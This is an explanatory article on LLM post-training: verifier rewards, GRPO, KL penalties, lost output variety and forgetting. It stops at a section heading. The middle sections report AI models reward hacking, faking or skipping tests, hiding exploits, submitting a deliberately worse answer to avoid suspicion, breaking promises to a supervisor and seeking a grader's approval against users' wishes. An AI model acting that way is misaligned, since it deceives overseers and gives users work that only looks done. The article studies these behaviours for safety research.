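Averaging over many rollouts corrects such errors, but the number needed depends on how much a choice affects the outcome. Suppose half the rollouts make a certain choice. If it raises the chance of success from 25% to 75%, a dozen rollouts are enough for the difference to reach about two standard errors. If it raises the chance from 49% to 51%, that takes about 10,000. Most single steps among hundreds are probably closer to the second case, and Microsoft AI samples only 128 rollouts per task. Training can still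 work because similar choices recur in thousands of tasks. For example, running the tests after an edit helps almost everywhere. Training provides much less evidence about a choice that matters in only one kind of task.

More detailed scores help somewhat. In its generated environments, Microsoft AI has an AI judge split each task into parts and grade them separately, so an agent that completes four parts out of five scores higher than one that completes none. Other graders reward efficient use of tools and penalise repeated commands. These scores still apply to the whole rollout, so they don't show which turn caused a failure. A value function could in principle estimate the chance of success after every turn, but GRPO was designed to work without one, and a value function would have to learn its estimates from the same final scores.

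### Where verifiers don't reach

RLVR needs a task that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can and to use learned rewards for open-ended help. A program can count the words in a condolence letter or check the sums in a business plan, but it cannot tell whether the letter is tactful or the plan is wise. A model trained only on those checks would improve at little else.

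The reward depends only on what the verifier checks. If it checks only the final answer to a maths problem, a derivation with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. Unreadable code likewise gets the same reward as clear code if both pass the tests. Training on many varied problems makes lucky errors less rewarding overall, because they rarely lead to the right answer on other problems, but it doesn't encourage readable code.

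A plain right-or-wrong reward also encourages guessing. "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while admitting ignorance always gets 0. For factual questions, Microsoft AI uses a finer scale. It prepares reference answers using a search system, and a judge rates each reply for correctness and confidence. A confident right answer gets the highest reward, a hesitant right answer gets less, admitting ignorance is neutral, and a confident wrong answer gets the largest penalty. If the highest and lowest rewards were 1 and −1, for example, a confident guess would be worthwhile only when it was more likely right than wrong.

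For tasks like these, developers can use an AI judge with a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls the judge's scores "semi-verifiable" rewards. The paper's full title describes post-training as "robust to erroneous rewards", but the study does not establish which errors lead to which results.

Verifiers can also work alongside learned rewards. Microsoft AI found them less prone to exploitation than other rewards and useful for stabilising training for general helpfulness. For instance, its AI judges tended to give long answers higher scores, so a program penalises answers whose length is outside the normal range for that kind of prompt. When instructions include constraints, a program first compares the answers in a group by whether they obey them. If all the answers score the same, a reward model's rating of their general quality decides which become more likely, so the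 policy can still learn from a group in which every answer passed.

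## Cheating and reward-seeking under automatic checks

A verifier can check a program's outputs accurately and still reward the wrong program. Unit tests cover only a few inputs, while users need the program to work on all of them. Suppose the shop from the pen question wants a function that charges £2 for each set of three pens and 80p for each pen left over. The verifier tests orders of 3, 4 and 12 pens. One program follows the pricing rule, another doesn't charge for leftover pens, and a third contains only the three expected answers.

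| Program | 3 pens | 4 pens | 12 pens | 20 pens (not tested) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | £2.00 | £2.80 | £8.00 | £13.60 | 1 |
| Forgets leftover pens | £2.00 | £2.00 | £8.00 | £12.00 | 0 |
| Lists the tested answers | £2.00 | £2.80 | £8.00 | no answer | 1 |

The third program is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. It is useless to the shop, yet it scores as well as the correct program and better than the program that needs only one more line.

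GRPO can make this worse on hard problems. If seven of eight attempts forget the leftover pens and the eighth lists the tested answers, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Microsoft AI skips problems that fewer than 10% of answers solve, which would exclude a trick that appears once in 128 answers but not one that a fifth of the answers use.

Hidden tests help because the model can't hard-code answers to inputs it hasn't seen. But an agent with access to a computer may be able to find the tests or change how they run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped.

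Models also exploit automatic checks outside programming. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model sees labelled examples and has to write a logical rule that explains them, such as "red shapes go left and blue shapes go right". Models trained with RLVR systematically stopped looking for such rules and instead listed the label of each example. The verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the output gave every example its correct label.

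EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems built to study this behaviour. It has 26 kinds of exploit, each with a verifier that the exploit can fool, plus one secure verifier for comparison. The simplest exploit only requires the program to contain a particular comment. A harder one involves a verifier that computes the expected answer from the same data it passes to the submitted program. A program meant to sort a list could empty the list instead, and the expected answer would become an empty list too. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models used untrained exploits significantly more often, with or without a prompt to hack. Fixing each exploit after a model finds it may not be enough, because practice with known exploits can make a model better at finding new ones.

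### Measuring how often models cheat

Reported cheating rates depend on how cheating is defined and how thoroughly people check for it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. It used a language model as a monitor to read the reasoning and actions in each attempt and flag violations. It then compared the monitor's results with cases that people had found. The monitor can miss cheating, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds.

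NIST, the US standards agency, also used an automated tool to search transcripts, then had people confirm each case of successful cheating. One category of cheating is "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a test task with information it would not have in the situation the test imitates. NIST's data came from earlier tests in which the models and number of attempts varied by benchmark, so its figures don't provide a fair ranking of models.

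Some cheating is elaborate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In METR's standard agent setup, the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had evaluated. The paper also cites an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos. That model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

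### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Listing test answers mainly wastes a programmer's time. The harm would be much greater if learning to cheat on tests also made a model worse in other ways, as fine-tuning models to write insecure code did. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, among others, in which training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

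*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found some of the same effect in open models. One of the most misaligned was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model first trained on synthetic documents. Prompting produced the more extreme individual examples, but some of the runs with synthetic documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment. Misalignment was also higher in a setting where the model reasoned about the hack than in one where it did not. This suggests that misalignment depends on what the model thinks it is doing as well as on the hacked code.

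If so, developers could reduce the damage by changing what the hack means to the model. Inoculation prompting does this by using a training prompt that permits or requests the behaviour developers expect to see. A model told that any way of passing the tests is acceptable isn't disobeying when it lists the answers. In the insecure-code experiments, explicitly asking for insecure code prevented the broad misalignment. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation prompting a partial remedy because it narrows the gap between what developers intend and what they reward, but they cite work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. Inoculation prompting also doesn't stop the hacking, so developers still have to repair the tests.

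### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward-seeking is a motive, unlike reward hacking, which is a behavior. A reward-seeking model has some idea of what its grader rewards and acts on it, even when that goes against what users or developers want. Meinke (2026) gives an example of each combination of the two in a December post in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*.

| | Not reward hacking | Reward hacking |
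|---|---|---|
| **Not reward-seeking** | A model solves a coding task as intended and never thinks about its score. | A program playing a boat-racing game goes round in circles because this earns points. |
| **Reward-seeking** | A model could fake its test results but decides that a grader would probably notice, so it does the work. | A model fakes its test results because it concludes that this will earn more reward. |

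The boat program has no concept of a reward, so its trick is weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere. A model that behaves well because a grader might notice cheating is more worrying, because it looks like an honest model until it detects signs that nobody is checking or that the check is easy to fool.

Meinke, a researcher at Apollo Research who co-wrote the reward-seeking study, argues that current models have developed this tendency fairly consistently. As an example of the danger, he cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He writes that nobody had rewarded break-ins during training, but the models reasoned their way to them in pursuit of a high score.

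Models sometimes write down their reasoning about what a grader will reward. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should ignore the user, and it answered 4.

Counting such passages is not a reliable measure of reward-seeking, though. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of their reasoning, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of attempts. They therefore sometimes acted on the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model can also discuss a grader at length and then do what the user asked.

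### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The beliefs were deliberately false and often absurd, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop in code. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model might not have believed it or might have realised that it was being tested. When a prompt presented GPT-5.5 with a conflict between grader and user, the model treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

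The researchers trained the beliefs into the model instead. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which graders or other authorities had a certain preference, and had a language model expand it into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents with the ordinary next-token loss. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preference, because the model might then have just copied the behavior.

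Teaching a model only about the grader gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that graders reward single quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may be seeking the reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. This problem arose in early experiments. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

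The researchers removed the ambiguity by training two copies of each model on opposite stories. For one copy, the grader prefers single quotation marks and the users prefer double ones. For the other, the preferences are the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of single quotes when the grader prefers double)

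A model that always follows the grader's preference has a gap of 1, one that always follows users' preference has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. The researchers also compared two ways of building lists and two ways of handling errors. They chose styles with no right answer so that a model's view of good code would affect the results less. They also replaced users with OpenAI's leadership in some comparisons and, as a control, with a fictional European regulation that models had little reason to follow.

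To check the method, they trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please. They also used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. On the choice between ways of building lists, GPT-OSS-120B already had an average gap of 33 percentage points when OpenAI released it, before anyone trained it to cheat. The gap rose to 86 points after Redwood's training. It rose much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less thoroughly.

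### Broken promises during the o3 run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to several versions of o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

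Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish a coding task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

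| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68, compared with about 2 earlier. The 9% isn't reassuring, because that copy kept its promises against what it had learned of its leadership's wishes, when it believed honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, also showed a much larger gap late in training than earlier.

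The late model's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. The similar rates suggest that it already behaved much as if finishing the task was what counted. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more likely to think about it. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

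The study can't show the model's ultimate goal. The model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or to avoid being retrained and so protect some other goal. Both motives lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present, but a model protecting another goal would stop cooperating once the grader could no longer affect that goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a common reaction to o3's reasoning at the end of its capabilities training was that the model sought reward only within the current task and was therefore less worrying. The measurements on o3 can't confirm that its reward-seeking was limited in this way.

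The method also has limits. Højmark and colleagues claim to have measured reward-seeking only in the kinds of task they tested, and they can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority over another. In some test environments, the models seldom recalled the beliefs.

If the tendency is real, it is hard to train away. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets the same reward as an honest one, so the reward doesn't favour honesty. Punishing a reward-seeker for lying in one setting may teach it only that graders punish lies in that setting. It may also do well on safety tests, since they are another kind of grader. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits faces the same difficulty.

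### The attempt with Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RLVR, but did not find it. vigji did the work during ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, and published the code, documents and results.

The difference may be due to the amount of reinforcement learning. Even in o3, the effect on broken promises was small early in the run, and Olmo's RLVR almost certainly used far less computing power than OpenAI's. A model also needs some idea of what a grader is before it can try to please one, and a smaller model may have a vaguer idea than o3.

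The models had also been through different training beforehand. Olmo had gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before RLVR, and some evidence suggests this matters. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model said it was being tested, on five safety benchmarks. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised it substantially, DPO lowered it, and RLVR raised it again. It roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter versions whose only difference was that one had about three more weeks of RLVR. Reinforcement learning therefore made Olmo more likely to mention tests, but vigji found no sign that it made the model side with graders. This suggests that a model may learn to notice tests without learning to act to please the grader.

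The measurement could also have missed reward-seeking in Olmo. Even in the original study, models did not always recall the beliefs implanted in them, and a model that doesn't recall what its grader likes will show no gap, whatever its motives. Testing a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would help to settle this, as the three trained versions of GPT-OSS-120B did for the original method. For now, the evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes mainly from one OpenAI training run. The Olmo result is a reason to doubt that every run has this effect, but it is weak evidence about much longer runs.

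### Why some traits spread during training

Whether reward-seeking grows depends on what reinforcement learning selects for. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. A trait can be anything that some rollouts show and others don't, such as mentioning the grader. They tested the framework on several reinforcement learning setups and models. They aim to measure which traits training favours instead of relying on arguments about which traits to expect.

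A simplified calculation shows what such a pressure looks like. Suppose a share f of rollouts show a trait, and these earn D more reward on average than the others. If a small update reweights rollouts in proportion to their reward, the share changes by

change in f = η × f × (1 − f) × D

where η is the size of the step. With η at 0.1 and D at 0.5, a trait found in 1% of rollouts rises to about 1.05%, while one found in half of them rises to 51.25%. A rare trait therefore grows slowly at first, even if it is very profitable. The trait doesn't have to cause the higher reward, either. If a model happens to mention the grader mostly in its more careful attempts, D is positive and the habit spreads along with the care. Real training is more complicated, because an update on one answer also changes how the model responds to other prompts.

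TSD predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader. Suppose, for example, that each batch multiplies the odds of any successful strategy by 1.1, and that reward-seeking starts out a thousandth as common as a task-specific habit that works equally well. In 100 batches from one environment, both grow by the same factor, so reward-seeking stays a thousandth as common. If the 100 batches are split equally among ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit gets only ten batches and grows 2.6-fold. Reward-seeking works in all ten environments, so it grows nearly 14,000-fold and ends up about five times as common as each habit.

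*Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is almost a straight line. Both the essay's toy model and the invented example assume that a model can apply what it learns about graders in one task to other tasks, which hasn't yet been shown for real models. In the Olmo result, this transfer may not have happened, or the training may have been too short.

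Developers usually counter narrow tricks, such as listing test answers or skipping tests, by training in varied environments, because each trick works in only a few of them. If TSD is right, the same variety favours a more general strategy that is harder to notice. More reliable verifiers don't fully solve this problem, since a reward-seeking model facing a perfect check does exactly what the developers want until it meets a situation without one.

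### Reading the reasoning

Developers look for cheating and reward-seeking in a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given this reasoning catch more misbehaviour than monitors given only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The reasoning of leading models was generally, though not perfectly, transparent.

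RLVR can make a model's reasoning harder to read, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mix of languages showed. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), Koller proves that RLVR allows the language of the reasoning to drift without limit, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In his experiments, strange or apparently meaningless language appeared when a model had to learn reasoning that could not be drawn out of the base model. He also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, and concludes that developers may have to choose between readable reasoning and performance in the most advanced training.

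Models can be aware of graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's study of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, internal activity differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation was therefore helping the model score well, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had strengthened it.

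## What each stage optimises, compared on one example

Each stage of training takes its signal from a different source, so each encourages different mistakes. For example, flattery and faked tests both score well on the objectives that produced them.

| Stage | Source of the signal | What gets a score | Whose text the model trains on | What a perfect optimiser would do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
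| Pretraining and mid-training | The next token of existing text | Every token | Other writers' | Match how often each continuation occurs | Repeats common errors, or doesn't answer at all |
| SFT | Example answers | Every token of the answer | People's or another model's | Match how often each answer occurs in the examples | Learns the style without the substance |
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to human choices | The whole answer | Its own | Shift its answers towards those with high predicted approval | Flattery and padding |
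| RLAIF | An AI judge, directly or through a reward model | The whole answer | Its own | Shift its answers towards those the judge prefers | Takes on the judge's errors |
| RLVR | A verifier | The whole answer or task | Its own | Shift its answers towards those that pass | Exploits gaps in the check |

DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF but trains on fixed pairs of answers. Some developers also use process reward models, which grade each step of a solution and are described in Yang and colleagues' survey of reinforcement learning methods. Lightman and colleagues trained one on steps that people had labelled. Later researchers estimated the labels from extra rollouts instead, but those labels were often worse.

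### The pen question under each signal

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers the question about 12 pens with A (plain and correct) 50% of the time, B (friendly, but wrong at £6) 40% of the time and C (another exercise) 10% of the time. Suppose also that the labellers liked B's tone and didn't check the sum, so the reward model scores A at 1, B at 2 and C at −1.

With β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by e to the power of the reward. This gives 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 for A, 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96 for B and 0.1 × 0.37 = 0.04 for C. Dividing by their total, 4.35, gives 31%, 68% and 1%. The table shows the results of the same formula for other rewards, along with two cases of next-token training, where the optimum matches the text.

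| Signal | Scores for A, B, C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | none | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Web pages, 60% of which continue with another exercise | none | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| SFT on 95 copies of A and 5 of B | none | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Reward model, β = 1 | 1, 2, −1 | 31% | 68% | 1% |
| Reward model, β = 0.1 | 1, 2, −1 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| Verifier, β = 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
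| Verifier, β = 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| AI judge that gets the sum right, β = 1 | 1, 0, −1 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| AI judge that gets the sum wrong, β = 1 | −1, 2, −1 | 6% | 93% | 1% |

The starting policy does not affect the optimum in the two next-token rows, but it does in every row with a reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

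A low β helps when the reward comes from the verifier and does great harm when it comes from the reward model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that two answers end up equally likely when the gap between their rewards equals β times the gap between the logarithms of their starting probabilities. A starts ahead of B by log(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, but B's reward is 1 point higher, so B becomes the more common answer at any β below about 4.5. A higher β keeps A more common, but only by holding the policy close to a starting point where half the answers are already bad.

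The verifier gives B and C the same score, so B stays four times as likely as C. It would also score a rude correct answer as highly as a polite one. An AI judge can score both tone and correctness. In the table, the judge scores B's tone as highly as the labellers did but takes off 2 points for a wrong sum. If the judge itself miscalculates the price as £6, it takes the points off A instead, and the result is worse than with the labellers who never checked the sum.

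A judge that catches the error only sometimes can still be useful, because training responds to the average reward. With β at 1, A overtakes B once the judge catches the error more than 39% of the time. With β at 0.1, the threshold is 49%.

### The two directions of KL divergence

Next-token training and KL-penalised reinforcement learning both move the policy towards a target distribution, which is the training text for the first and the reward-weighted optimum for the second. Lambert explains that they measure the gap to the target in opposite directions. Next-token training minimises the forward divergence, KL(target ‖ policy), which averages over answers drawn from the target. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, KL(policy ‖ target), which averages over answers drawn from the policy.

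Suppose the target splits evenly between A and another correct reply, D, which works out the price of one pen and multiplies by 12. These are the divergences for four policies, in nats:

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% A, 50% D | 0 | 0 |
| 99% A, 1% D | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 100% A | infinite | 0.69 |
| 45% A, 45% D, 10% C | 0.11 | infinite |

Giving D zero probability makes the forward divergence infinite but adds little to the reverse divergence. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image-generating diffusion models, states this contrast formally. A model trained to predict text therefore has to leave some probability for everything in the data, even if some of that probability goes to nonsense such as C. A reward-maximising policy can settle on a few good answers, but is penalised heavily for giving probability to any answer the target rules out.

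The choice of direction is partly practical. Estimating the forward divergence requires samples from the target. Developers have these when the target is a body of text, but nobody can sample directly from the ideal policy, which is the target in reinforcement learning. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning uses the reverse divergence because estimating it requires samples only from the policy being trained. The paper's method approximates the forward divergence within each group of answers.

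GX-Chen and colleagues argue that people make too much of this distinction. A network flexible enough to match its target exactly reaches a divergence of zero in either direction, as in the first row of the table. Whether the target itself is varied matters more, and with the usual settings it often isn't.

If two answers get the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their starting probabilities. Suppose the starting policy gives A 45% of the time and D 5% of the time. If a verifier accepts both, A stays nine times as common as D at any β. If the rewards differ even slightly and the penalty is weak, the optimal policy almost never gives the lower-reward answer. With β at 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 2.6 × 10^43 times as likely as one that started out equally common.

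They propose giving each rare good answer a bonus of β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than the most common good answer. For D with β at 0.1, the bonus is 0.22, just enough to make the two replies equally likely. In their experiments with language models and with models that design molecules, the bonus improved both quality and variety.

Developers can also reverse the direction of the penalty, using KL(ref ‖ π) to hold the policy near its starting point. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this doesn't prevent collapse either if the reward gap is large enough relative to β. In the verifier example with β at 0.1, the reversed penalty still puts about 95% of the probability on A. More variety also isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both penalties on maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and the usual direction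 worked better, probably because the reversed one kept the answers more random than the task required.

### How much variety training removes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike, in wording and in meaning, than those of the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Its summaries of different posts were also more alike, but only slightly. But RLHF gave better results on unfamiliar inputs, most clearly on instructions that combined several steps.

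Kirk and colleagues then strengthened the KL penalty to try to recover the variety, but variety fell further. According to the formula for the optimum, it should have risen, because a larger β brings the optimal policy closer to the more varied fine-tuned model. Their trained policies were therefore probably some way from the optimum, which limits how much the formula can explain about real training runs.

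Kirk and colleagues studied one recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at every stage, on 15 tasks. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model and were then trained on examples from more varied sources. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained, averaged over the tasks.

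| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of variety, although it minimises the divergence that favours covering everything. It covers only what is in its data, and two related teachers produce similar text. Reinforcement learning changed average variety little in any of the three lines but had larger effects on single tasks. On school maths, it removed 37% of the base model's variety from the Instruct line.

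RL-Zero's 93% is less impressive than it looks, because the RL-Zero models also improved less. They solved 50% to 61% of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Longer training might well have narrowed them more.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one set of Python problems, 57% to 64% in maths and 83% for instructions with checkable constraints. In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and the finished models' stories about as varied as 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. This training therefore helps a reader who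 wants one good story but may not help someone who wants several different ideas.

Less variety also makes repeated sampling less useful. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's school maths score by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. When the Think models had to answer without reasoning first, their accuracy fell but their answers didn't become more varied, so the narrowing came from what they had learned rather than from the reasoning format.

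### Bits per rollout

The stages also differ in how much a model can learn from each example. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If a policy passes a check with probability p, the result carries on average

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. A result that is almost certain in advance tells the policy almost nothing, which is another reason to filter problems by difficulty. Microsoft AI's limits of 10% and 80% keep problems whose rollouts carry at least 0.47 bits each.

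Text provides a training signal at every token. The four predicted words of "Water boils at 100 degrees" had a total loss of 3.69 nats, or 5.3 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information at the start of pretraining and about 3 later. At 3 bits per token, 128,000 tokens of text provide 384,000 bits. A pass-or-fail reward for a rollout of that length provides at most one bit, and the policy has to generate all 128,000 tokens to get it.

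Human preferences are a sparse signal too. Four answers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking of four carries at most 4.6 bits. Nine can be ranked in 362,880 orders, which raises the limit to 18.5 bits. The 33,207 rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model therefore held at most 77 kilobytes of information, less than many photographs. Rubrics and process reward models can provide more information by scoring answers in finer detail. For example, marking each of ten steps right or wrong can provide up to 10 bits.

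The AI company Thinking Machines tested one consequence in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. Its smallest version adds about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model. Sampling 32 answers to each of 10,000 maths problems yields at most 320,000 bits of information from the rewards, one per answer, so 3 million parameters should be ample. In the company's experiments, reinforcement learning worked as well with this smallest version as it did when training all the weights.

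Such figures limit how many bits a reinforcement learning run can supply, but they don't measure how much those bits matter. They therefore don't establish that reinforcement learning can only bring out what a base model already does, although the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that people use them to argue this. Most of the information in a text concerns its wording, while a verifier's single bit records whether the answer was right. Twenty such bits are in principle enough to pick out one strategy from a million, provided the policy can already produce it.

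### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Models often lose old abilities while learning a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning doesn't necessarily cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning, even though its direction of KL divergence favours covering the whole target distribution. In fine-tuning, the target is the set of new examples, which don't include the old abilities. Stretching the policy to cover those examples can therefore lower the probability of responses that use the old abilities.

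Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT and GRPO directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Because training settings affect how much a model forgets, they trained dozens of models and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. The GRPO models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, while the SFT models scored much worse, with the sharpest drop in maths.

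The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. How much the weights changed was a much poorer predictor.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning training on answers the policy already gives. Suppose half of a policy's answers to the pen question are right. Training it to give only those answers, in their original proportions, produces a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original policy. They prove that no policy that is always right can be closer to the original. Suppose instead that an expert's example answer uses wording the original policy would produce once in 1,000 attempts. Training the policy to give that answer every time produces a divergence of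 log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the result is no more correct than the first trained policy.

The image experiment tested this account. A small network learned to label each handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity (odd or even), so each image had several correct labels. SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used arbitrary correct labels, but less when it used the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers a model trains on, and developers could get much of it by fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers.

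In a concurrent study, Lai and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to its learning from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested both explanations on the chemistry task. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused roughly as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that used wrong answers, but from another model, caused roughly as much as SFT. This favours Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation, though the test covered only one task and one small model.

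An older result fits less well. Ouyang and colleagues tried a much stronger KL penalty on InstructGPT, but it didn't fully restore the model's lost test scores. It should have done so if divergence on the new task completely determined forgetting.

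## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out those of the base model

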